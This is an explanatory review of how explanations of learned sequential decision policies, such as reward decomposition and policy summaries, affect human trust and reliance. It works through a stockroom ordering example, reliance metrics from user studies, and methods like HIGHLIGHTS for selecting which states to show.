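# How explanations of learned sequential decision policies affect human trust and reliance

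## What is a learned sequential policy, and what can a person be shown of it?

A learned sequential policy is a rule, trained on data or in simulation, that picks an action in every situation of a task where each action affects later situations. Driving and keeping a warehouse stocked are both such tasks. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that by October 2025 was reordering every product on Alibaba's retail platform Tmall, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

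People who work with such policies still have to accept or overrule their recommendations, watch them run, or decide whether to use them at all. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning build displays to help with this. They hope to improve trust (a person's attitude towards the policy) and reliance (what the person does with its advice). What a display can show depends on what the policy consists of.

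### A stockroom in numbers

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, a stockroom sells goods in boxes of five units. Each evening the manager counts the stock, which is 0, 5, 10 or 15 units, and orders 0, 5 or 10 more, as long as the total doesn't exceed the room's limit of 15. The delivery arrives before opening time the next day. Customers that day want nothing (probability ¼), 5 units (½) or 10 units (¼), and a customer who finds the shelf empty goes elsewhere. Each unit sold earns €8. A delivery costs €10 whatever its size, and each unit left at closing time costs €0.40 to store.

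The state, *s*, is the evening's stock count, and the action, *a*, is the order. The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is the money the stockroom can expect to make the next day after paying for delivery and storage. The transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance of each stock level *s*′ on the following evening. For example, with 5 units on the shelf and 10 on order, the next day starts with 15 units and ends with 15, 10 or 5, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. A policy π assigns an action π(*s*) to every state. Some policies instead assign probabilities to the possible actions in each state.

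The remaining quantity is the action value, or Q-value. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)), summed over all next states *s*′.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a euro earned one day later counts as 90 cents. The best policy for this stockroom orders 10 units when the shelf holds 0 or 5, and nothing when it holds 10 or 15. Under that policy, ordering 10 at a stock of 5 brings €26 the next day and €290.25 in discounted reward afterwards, so *Q*(5, 10) = €316.25.

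Nobody has to know the demand probabilities to find such a policy. Reinforcement learning finds it by trial and error, and Q-learning is one of its simplest methods. The learner keeps a table with a guess for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each day:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *r* is now the reward actually received, the maximum runs over the orders *a*′ possible in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Say the guess for ordering 10 at a stock of 5 is €300. The stockroom sells 5 units the next day, makes €26 and ends at 10 units, where the best guess is €320. The new evidence points to 26 + 0.9 × 320 = €314, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises to €301.40. The learner mostly places the order with the highest entry and now and then a random one, so that it keeps trying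 alternatives. In a teaching example of this method for a firm that stores up to 20 items, QuantEcon's *Inventory Management via Q-Learning*, the policy is still poor after 10,000 steps and differs noticeably from the best one after a million. After five million it closely resembles it. Larger tasks have too many states for a table, and a neural network estimates the values or chooses the action directly.

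### Three displays of the same policy

It is evening and the shelf holds 5 units. The simplest display shows only the recommendation to order 10. The manager has only past experience with the system to help decide whether to follow the recommendation.

A fuller display adds a reason. One way to build it is reward decomposition, which splits each action value into the kinds of reward that make it up. For tonight's three possible orders, the split looks like this:

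| Order tonight | Sales | Deliveries | Storage | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | €390.00 | −€50.51 | −€27.05 | €312.44 |
| 5 units | €400.00 | −€57.25 | −€29.00 | €313.75 |
| 10 units | €400.00 | −€52.75 | −€31.00 | €316.25 |

Ordering nothing risks €10 of lost sales. Ordering 5 avoids that, but the next delivery comes sooner, which adds €4.50 in delivery charges and saves only €2 on storage. This is a local explanation, an account of why the policy chooses one action in one state.

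The last display leaves reasons out and covers every stock level:

| Stock this evening | Order |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 10 units |
| 5 units | 10 units |
| 10 units | nothing |
| 15 units | nothing |

This is a policy summary, or global explanation, which displays what the policy does across many states. From it, the manager can see that the policy never orders 5 units, that it will order nothing tomorrow unless the stock has fallen back to 5, and that the order depends only on the stock count. A manager who knows that the street will be closed tomorrow therefore has a good reason to overrule the policy, which the words "order 10" would not have provided.

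Laying a policy out like this can also expose faults. The 2025 paper *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* plots a learned ordering policy against units on the shelf and units on their way. Theory requires the order to shrink as either number grows, but the paper reports that in parts of the plot it does not. Someone who saw only one order at a time would have been unlikely to notice this.

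### Why one-off prediction is a poor guide

Much of what researchers know about how people respond to AI advice comes from studies of one-off predictions, such as labelling an image. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a "flurry of work" on decision support for such tasks before turning to sequences. These findings may not apply to sequential decisions, because a sequence changes what makes a recommendation good.

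In the earlier example with 5 units on the shelf, ordering nothing brings in the most money the next day (€29.50), followed by ordering 5 (€28) and ordering 10 (€26). The action values rank these three orders in reverse. So a sensible manager who looks only one day ahead will think the policy's correct choice is wrong. The gap is only a few euros here, but it can be large. *MDP- Inventory Replenishment* (Bricker, 2001) describes a store with an average demand of three units a day. Ordering just enough for the next day's expected demand costs 16.81 per day on average. The best policy, which waits until stock is down to two and then fills up to six, costs 9.79.

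Mistakes in sequential decisions also change the situations that follow, whereas mislabelling one image does not affect the next. If the manager overrules the policy tonight and orders nothing, the shelf will be empty tomorrow evening with probability ¾, which could not have happened after an order of 10. Doing this once costs €3.81 in expected future reward, and doing it every time the stock stands at 5 costs about €17, because the shortage keeps recurring.

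Explanation methods borrowed from image labelling have a related problem. Feature attribution scores each input by its influence on the output. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that, when applied to a policy, this may reveal which features led to an action, but not how the action serves the long-term goal or how the agent expects to deal with what might follow. Feature attribution would be unhelpful in the stockroom because the stock count is the only input, so all the influence would be attributed to it.

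Delayed outcomes make it hard for people to learn from results when to follow a policy. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command a simulated naval battle for up to seven minutes per game. Once a minute, two learned advisers, one for attack and one for defence, suggested how many aircraft to send. After bad games, the players often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the failure and tended to blame one of the advisers. The sample is small, and no group played a version with immediate outcomes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of delay from that of having two advisers. Like a learning algorithm, the players had to work out which earlier decisions had led to a later result, but they had six games in which to do so rather than five million steps.

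### Sorting the formats

Researchers have no agreed way of classifying these displays. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain (the policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action) and how they explain it. To study trust and reliance, it helps to sort displays by what the person receives: how many states the display covers, what information it gives about them, and which medium it uses.

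| Format | Scope | Content | Typical medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | one state | action | text or speech |
| Narrowed choice | one state | a set of actions to choose from | list |
| Saliency map | one state | reason: which inputs mattered | shaded image |
| Reward decomposition | one state | reason: which rewards mattered | bar chart or table |
| Outcomes of actions not taken | one state | predicted consequences | images or video |
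| Selected examples of behaviour | several states | actions | video clips |
| Decision tree, rules or order table | whole policy | actions | diagram, text or program |

An explanation's scope is easy to confuse with its content. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) contrasts giving a reason for one action with showing stretches of behaviour from which people can build a mental model of the agent. That is a fair description of the two traditions, but they differ in both scope and content. The order table covers more states than the reward decomposition, and it also omits the reasons. If managers did better with the table, the comparison would not show which difference had helped. Adding a column of reasons to the table would separate the two effects. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning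 Agents* (2022) similarly combines the two kinds of information. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) offers a different kind of content by showing what would have followed from another action.

Formats also differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the policy does. The order table is the policy written out. A decision tree can also be the policy, if the designers trained it in that form. Otherwise it is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a neural network and sometimes departs from it. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate afterwards. The difference matters for reliance because a person who studies an unfaithful surrogate learns when to rely on the surrogate, not on the policy it is meant to explain.

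Four rows are enough for the stockroom. For Tmall no table would do. The state there includes the product's category and supplier, coming promotions, recent trends on social media and every shipment on its way. Part of the difficulty goes away if the designers build the policy in a readable form. Xie and colleagues have the network output a target level for total stock, and the order is whatever is missing:

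order = max(target − total stock, 0).

A planner can compare a target of 400 units with past experience without knowing how the network arrived at it. Unless every state can be shown, somebody has to choose which ones to show, and the rules for choosing them are a separate subject. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that summaries suit visual tasks but not other kinds of input, such as a personal assistant's. That seems right for video clips but too strong for summaries in general, because a plain table works well when the state is a single number.

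### Four ways of working with a policy

Which display is useful depends on what the person has to decide. In the examples so far, the policy recommends each order and a manager accepts, changes or rejects it. The manager makes a decision at every step and usually has time to read a reason for the recommendation. This arrangement is common in experiments. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, coded 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that people accepted or rejected a recommendation in 18 of them.

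The system could also send its orders to the supplier by itself, while the manager watches and can step in. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, formalize this supervising role. In their model, the human can stop the agent at any step and act in its place for *h* steps, at a cost *c*. The human has to balance preventing the agent's errors against incurring this cost unnecessarily. Menkes et al. propose showing the supervisor a summary of the policy beforehand, because someone supervising a self-driving car cannot read an explanation for every moment and decide at once whether to grab the wheel. Supervisors can be more or less involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an approver, whom the agent consults at failures and risky moments, from an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

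When delegating, the manager has to decide in advance. Before going away for August, the manager must choose whether to leave the ordering to the policy, and for which products. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes a delegator, who gives instructions upfront, from a supervisor, who can adjust them as things change. A reason for tonight's order is of little use to a manager who will be away tomorrow. The manager needs to know how the policy behaves over the whole range of states it may meet, and how it compares with the alternatives.

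The system in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* by Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) gives small-business owners this kind of choice. If a neural network performs better than a readable rule (refill to a fixed level once stock falls to a set point), the owner can query the network for each order or adopt the rule. Before the owner adopts the rule, the system tells them how much worse it performs, 20.5% in one illustration. How real owners would choose remains an open question, because the evaluation used a language model trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people to imitate managers, and its main result concerns inventory costs.

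In the last role, the human and the agent both act. For example, they might cook together in the video game *Overcooked*, or share a storeroom for which the policy orders paper and the manager orders ink. The person may have no recommendation to accept or control to take back, but has to anticipate the agent's next moves and fit their own around them. Examples of the agent's behaviour should therefore be more useful here than a justification of its last move.

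Reliance therefore differs by role. It can mean accepting an order, leaving the system running, giving the policy a month of decisions, or letting the policy handle paper while the person handles ink. Hughes and Habli sorted most of their 54 experiments into five types of team, and doubt that findings from one type transfer to another. The same doubt applies to explanation formats, since a table that helps a manager decide whether to hand August over to the policy may not help one who has ten seconds to approve tonight's order.

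## How do experiments tell appropriate reliance from mere trust?

A person can trust a policy without relying on it, and the reverse. In a widely used 2004 definition, John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The stockroom manager, on the other hand, may trust the ordering policy but overrule it tonight because the street will be closed tomorrow. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what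 people do.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the policy where it is better than their own judgment and overrules it where it is worse. Following bad advice is overreliance, and rejecting good advice is underreliance. How often a person should overrule the policy depends on whether they can recognise its errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to spot, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all the stockroom policy's errors were random and it still ordered better than the manager on average, the manager would do best never to overrule it.

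Decision quality is how good the resulting actions are, whoever chose them. A manager who ignores a mediocre policy and orders well has high decision quality without relying on the policy.

### What researchers measure

| Measure | What the researcher records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" | whether people act on the attitude |
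| Switching | how often people give up their own first choice for the advice | whether the advice was better |
| Taking control | when and how often a supervisor steps in, for example in a driving task | whether stepping in helped, and whether a supervisor who did nothing approved or wasn't watching |
| Delegation for money | whether people let the policy act when their pay depends on the result | in which states they expect it to do well, and whether they just wanted to save effort |
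| Predicting the next action | how often people guess what the policy will do | whether they can tell if that action is a good one |
| Reward earned | the total reward over the task | whether it came from good use of the policy, the person's own skill or luck |

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect, and they are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated moderately with how often people followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in following. Higher trust can also accompany worse decisions. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people with a general inclination to trust such systems gave higher trust ratings and switched to the AI's answer more often, but they were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI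 was wrong.

Asking people to predict the policy's next action seems a more objective test. It can show whether a policy summary has taught them what the policy will do, which a supervisor needs to know, but not whether they can tell when the policy is wrong. Suppose the stockroom policy had a fault and ordered nothing when the shelf was empty. A manager who had studied its order table would correctly predict "nothing", but following that advice for a single evening would cost €31.38 in expected future reward. Another manager, who had never seen the table but knew that an empty shelf needs filling, would fail the prediction test and make the right decision.

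*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, neither performance on proxy tasks, such as guessing the AI's answer, nor subjective ratings predicted performance on the actual decisions.

### Two rates in place of one

A simple way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often people's final decisions match correct advice and depart from incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this gives credit for coincidence. A manager who would have ordered 10 units anyway has not relied on the policy by ordering 10. They therefore have people decide once without advice, then show the advice and let them decide again. Only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ can show reliance, and these cases yield two rates:

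relative AI reliance = (times the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it) / (times the person was wrong and the advice was right)

relative self-reliance = (times the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm) / (times the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Someone who followed all advice would score 1 and 0.

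Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned 12 cents per correct answer. The AI adviser was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that had influenced the verdict highlighted in the text.

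| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when they should have | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm when they should have | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Judging by the trust ratings alone, the highlighting made no difference. People's behaviour suggests that it did, although the increase in switching is only just significant (p = 0.05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people didn't simply follow the AI more often, because then they would also have held firm significantly less. The data are too limited to show this, because with samples of this size the result is compatible with a fall in holding firm of up to about ten points, as large as the rise in switching.

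In other experiments, the two rates moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered. They also held firm against incorrect advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates have wide margins (the drop in holding firm is between 1.0 and 24.6%), so their direction is more certain than their size.

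An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide a drop in how often people override wrong advice. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

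### Switching in practice

Spillner and colleagues describe in more detail how people switch. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they studied one-off decisions. People used a table of grades and background data to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The researchers built the AI to be right about 11 of the 15 students. Some people saw no explanation, while the rest saw which data had most influenced the AI's suggestion, either as highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

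When the AI disagreed with their first choice, the 283 people in the analysis switched to its suggestion in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

The three explanation formats carried the same information, but only the bar chart and the text made people significantly more likely to switch. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Experienced people who read text explanations switched in 51.1% and 36.9% of these cases. Spillner and colleagues call accepting wrong advice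 "overtrust", but they measured overreliance, because they recorded what people did and not what they felt.

Some participants may hardly have read the explanations. Participants spent less than five seconds on an explanation in 44.8% of cases, and 87% of those tested missed an instruction the researchers had hidden in one. The AI had agreed with the person's first choice in all of these tests, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

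These results come from an exploratory analysis that Spillner and colleagues ran after failed attention tests made them give up their original plan. The figures for experienced and inexperienced people are only descriptive. The test comparing 48% with 34% treats all decisions as independent, although each person made as many as 15, so it overstates how precise the difference is.

### The price of asking for a first choice

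Recording a first choice makes switching visible, but studies that Spillner and colleagues review suggest it may also change how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people who first decided on their own agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation immediately. Green and Chen (2019) found that deciding first improved joint performance. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice, one of which asked for a first choice. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

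In Spillner and colleagues' data, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. This reluctance could protect them from bad advice or make them stick with their own mistakes. Another 150 people in the study saw the AI's suggestion immediately, but the published analysis excludes them because they had no earlier choice to compare with their final one.

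Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show people the advice from the start, because many real decisions involve no separate human judgment beforehand and because people asked for one may anchor on their first guess. With this design, however, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the advice was influenced by it. In sequential tasks, the choice of design depends partly on how quickly people must act. A stockroom manager can write down an order each evening before looking at the recommendation, but a driver can't stop at every moment to record what they would have done.

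### Why errors need weights

Even when both rates are known, it may not be clear which of two groups relied on the advice better. Suppose each group disagrees with an adviser 60 times, and the adviser is right in 40 of those cases and wrong in 20. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the adviser is wrong, the person's first choice was right.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 28 of 40 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
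| Held firm when the advice was wrong | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct final decisions | 36 | 40 |
| Good advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Bad advice followed | 12 | 16 |
| Loss, if these errors cost 1 and 5 | 72 | 84 |

Group 2 is right more often, but it is no better at telling good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy to expect from people who follow a share *A* of the advice without any idea of when it is right:

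expected accuracy = *A* × (AI accuracy) + (1 − *A*) × (1 − AI accuracy).

The adviser was right in two thirds of these 60 disagreements. Group 1 switched to the advice 40 times, and switching that often at random would give 33.3 correct decisions on average. Group 2 switched 52 times, which would give 37.3. Each group made 2.7 more correct decisions than random switching would give, so group 2's lead of four correct decisions comes entirely from following more advice.

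Whether following more advice is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting good advice does 1 unit of harm and following bad advice does 5, the total harm is 12 + 60 = 72 units in group 1 and 4 + 80 = 84 in group 2. Group 2 does worse whenever following bad advice is more than twice as harmful as rejecting good advice.

In a sequential task, no fixed pair of costs will do, because the same kind of error can be trivial in one state and expensive in another. Rejecting the advice to order 10 units and ordering nothing costs the stockroom €3.81 when 5 units are left, but €31.38 when the shelf is empty. The natural weight for an error is the action value it gives up:

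loss = *Q*(*s*, best action) − *Q*(*s*, chosen action).

If *Q* belongs to the best policy, these losses also add up to the total reward that a person can expect to forgo, provided they are discounted and summed over all the states that the person's own choices lead to. A manager who starts with a stock of 5 and always orders nothing at that level makes that choice about 4.5 times after discounting, which gives the total loss of about €17 mentioned earlier.

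Weighting by lost action value also covers cases that the two rates leave out, such as those where the manager's first choice and the advice are both wrong. If the manager first wants to order nothing at a stock of 5 and a flawed policy advises 5 units, switching to the advice gains €1.31, even though the best order is 10. Unlike the reward actually earned, lost action value doesn't make a bad order look good after a day of lucky demand.

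The action values have to come from a source other than the policy being tested. A policy that picks the action with the highest value in its own estimates will always seem right by those estimates, so following it will never seem to reduce the reward. In a small task like the stockroom, researchers can calculate the best policy exactly. In larger tasks, they can simulate the results of each action or, failing that, use the total reward over many runs.

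### What the existing studies measured

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance. The counts below therefore cover only the more careful studies in the field.

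| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Share of decisions that agree with the AI | 8 |
| Share of decisions switched | 8 |

Researchers thus looked for overreliance more often than underreliance, although participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment mostly erred by rejecting good advice. Participants made a decision before seeing the advice in 20 of the 22 studies, and 20 studies used lay participants. Most tasks were classifications with a fixed right answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system. Accuracy, the most common measure, gives every error the same weight, which is defensible for a batch of hotel reviews but not for a series of orders.

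Research on explaining learned policies uses sequential tasks but often lacks the measurements needed to tell appropriate reliance from trust. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes researchers for routinely evaluating explanations without consulting any people. Researchers who do consult people often ask only for opinions about confidence or understanding, which do not show whether the explanation was useful in practice. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) covers work published between 2017 and 2025 and finds that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved decisions. A reported benefit of an explanation format may therefore be a higher rating or a better score at predicting the policy, with no evidence on whether people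 earned more reward.

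## How are the situations to be shown chosen?

A policy summary can usually show only a few states, so what people learn from it depends on how those states are chosen. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, found that the choice of states strongly affected how well people understood game-playing agents. They describe two approaches. Some researchers choose the states from which a learning algorithm could best reconstruct the policy, which requires assumptions about how people generalise. Others score each state by how interesting it is and show the highest-scoring ones, which is simpler to compute.

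An "interesting" situation is often defined as a critical one, where the choice of action affects the outcome much more than usual. Saulières counts 29 works on policy summaries, of which 13 show sequences of behaviour, eight show critical states and only two compare policies. Definitions of a critical state vary between works and can select different states from the same policy.

### Random sampling

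The simplest rule is to run the policy, record every state it passes through and draw some at random. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that this means choosing states by how often they occur. In the stockroom, the best policy leads to an empty shelf on one evening in eight, so a random draw usually shows a more routine evening. Random draws give people a fair picture of how the policy ordinarily behaves.

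Random sampling can miss rare events. If 5% of states are failures, ten independent draws have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of them, and 59 draws are needed to bring that chance below 5%. A random summary can also be unusually good or bad by luck, which is why the same study used ten of them for its driving task and five for Pacman.

### Scoring what is at stake

To find the states that matter, researchers usually compare the values of the available actions. Three scores are common:

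best minus average = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − (1/|*A*|) Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

best minus worst = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

best minus second best = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − the second-highest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here |*A*| is the number of actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use the average, and Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the worst action. Three invented states with three actions each show how much the choice matters:

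| State | Action values | Best − average | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 10, 2, 1 | 5.67 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 10, 10, 0 | 3.33 | 10 | 0 |

All three scores rate A as unimportant, but they differ in how they rank B and C. Best minus average is what the policy would lose by acting at random, and it ranks B first. Someone who sees B learns whether the policy finds the one action that works. Best minus worst is what the policy would lose by taking the worst action, and it ranks C first. Someone who sees C learns that the policy avoids a disaster, but may also wrongly infer that it prefers one of two equally good actions. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) ranks B above C, on the grounds that a state with several good actions is less critical than one with a single decisively better action.

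The scores also depend on how the designers list the actions. If C's bad action were listed three times under different names, its values would be 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and its best-minus-average score would rise to 6, ahead of B. Best minus worst doesn't change when actions are duplicated, but one absurd action is enough to make a state look important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score might make no sense where there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. The Pacman version in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* has nine actions, several of them redundant, so that study used best minus second best there, a score that puts C last.

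In the stockroom, the first two scores agree on the order:

| Stock this evening | Share of evenings | Best − average | Best − worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1/8 | €14.23 | €31.38 |
| 5 units | 3/8 | €2.10 | €3.81 |
| 10 units | 3/8 | €3.75 | €7.50 |
| 15 units | 1/8 | €0 | €0 |

When the room holds 15 units, it has no space for a delivery, so there is no decision to score. A summary limited to two states would show 0 and 10 units and leave out 5, the state where a manager who looks only one day ahead would disagree with the policy. The scores measure how much depends on a decision, not how much a viewer has to learn about it.

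### Using the spread of the policy's actions

If a policy assigns probabilities to actions, their spread offers another way to find critical states. Entropy measures the spread:

*H*(*s*) = −Σ π(*a* | *s*) ln π(*a* | *s*).

Huang and colleagues' entropy rule calls a state critical if *H*(*s*), the entropy of the policy's choice of action in that state, falls below a threshold. The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if it takes three actions equally often. The idea is that a policy acts consistently where the choice of action matters a lot and at random where it matters little.

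This works only if training has produced such a policy. Suppose the probability of each action is proportional to e^(*Q*/τ), where a higher τ means more random behaviour. With τ = 1, the entropies of A, B and C are 1.10, 0.004 and 0.69, so the rule correctly picks B. With τ = 0.01, the policy takes A's best action 99.995% of the time, even though that action is better by only 0.1. A's entropy falls to 0.0005, so A looks almost as critical as B.

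Huang and colleagues therefore train their policies to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, which favours random behaviour wherever it loses little reward. Without the bonus, training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, for which every state counts as critical. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) adopts the same bonus but calls the threshold arbitrary, and plots how decisive the policy is across 1,000 simulated runs instead of setting one. Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable in practice. A policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as the way it clips extreme actions.

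Recent work on other kinds of agents interprets entropy the opposite way. *CARL* (2025), a training method for AI agents, treats high-entropy states as critical, because several actions look plausible there and the best one is hard to identify. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate movements from a robot policy and measures how much they differ. The movements are similar while the arm moves through free space and differ more just before it grasps an object, when a good choice may matter more.

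The two readings are compatible, because a policy can spread its probabilities either when the actions are equally good or when training has not settled which is better. Entropy alone cannot separate these cases. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that situations of high confidence could show what an agent can do, and indecisive ones could show its limits. Designers need to know which of these their score selects. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes its score as negative entropy but prints the formula for entropy itself, so selecting high scores with the formula as printed would pick the least decisive states.

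### From scores to clips

A single frame of a game or a drive is hard to interpret without what came before it, so Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm produces short videos, each showing a selected state and the moments around it. To select the states, the algorithm runs the policy in simulation and scores each state by the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. It adds a state to the summary if there is room, or if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring one already there, which it then replaces. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as its point of comparison.

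In the Pacman experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games. Ten states in each clip came after the important state, to show what the action led to. After adding a clip, the algorithm skipped the next 50 states to keep the clips from overlapping. For comparison, Amir and Amir also made summaries from random clips and from the first clips of a game, which is like watching from the start until time runs out.

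Clips that don't overlap can still show nearly the same situation. Suppose the summary has room for two clips, and the simulation produces a narrow escape from a ghost (importance 9), then a chance to eat a power pill (4), then another narrow escape (10). HIGHLIGHTS drops the power pill and keeps both escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state in the summary, so the second escape replaces the first and the power pill stays.

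The variant can reject a clip that is more important than one it keeps. If the next event is a different kind of danger with importance 8, and the most similar clip is the escape with importance 10, the algorithm rejects the new clip but keeps the power pill clip, which has importance 4. The result also depends on the measure of similarity and the order of events. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead compares whole sets of clips and, whenever there is one clip too many, keeps the set with the greatest total diversity.

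Huang and colleagues remove near-duplicates by clustering. In their driving study, they

1. ran each policy for 10,000 time steps,
2. kept the 10% most critical states, which makes 1,000,
3. sorted these into ten clusters of similar states, and
4. showed the most critical state from each cluster.

Without the clusters, the ten top-scoring states could all come from one near-collision, since consecutive moments look alike and get similar scores. Huang and colleagues judged similarity by the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, the internal description from which the network computes its action. Designers therefore don't have to define similarity themselves, but this method can hide a fault. If the network doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, both may end up in the same cluster, and viewers will see only one of them.

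Whatever method is used, a summary chosen by importance does not show how often situations occur. A car that crashes in two of five clips may still crash rarely. Amir and Amir noticed that people sometimes justified their judgment of an agent by citing a single event in a clip, and they recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### States where two policies disagree

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two policies because they can leave out the states where the policies differ. For example, if a second stockroom policy orders nothing at a stock of 5 but otherwise matches the best policy, the gap between the best and worst actions is still largest at a stock of 0 and second largest at 10 for both policies. Summaries showing the two states with the largest gaps would therefore be identical, even though the second policy earns about €17 less when it starts with a stock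 of 5.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) selects states in which two policies choose different actions. One policy, the leader, plays while the algorithm checks what the other would do in each state. When they disagree, the other policy takes over for a few steps and the algorithm records where it ends up. The simulation then returns to the point of disagreement and the leader continues. Because the leader determines which situations arise, the algorithm repeats the procedure with the roles reversed.

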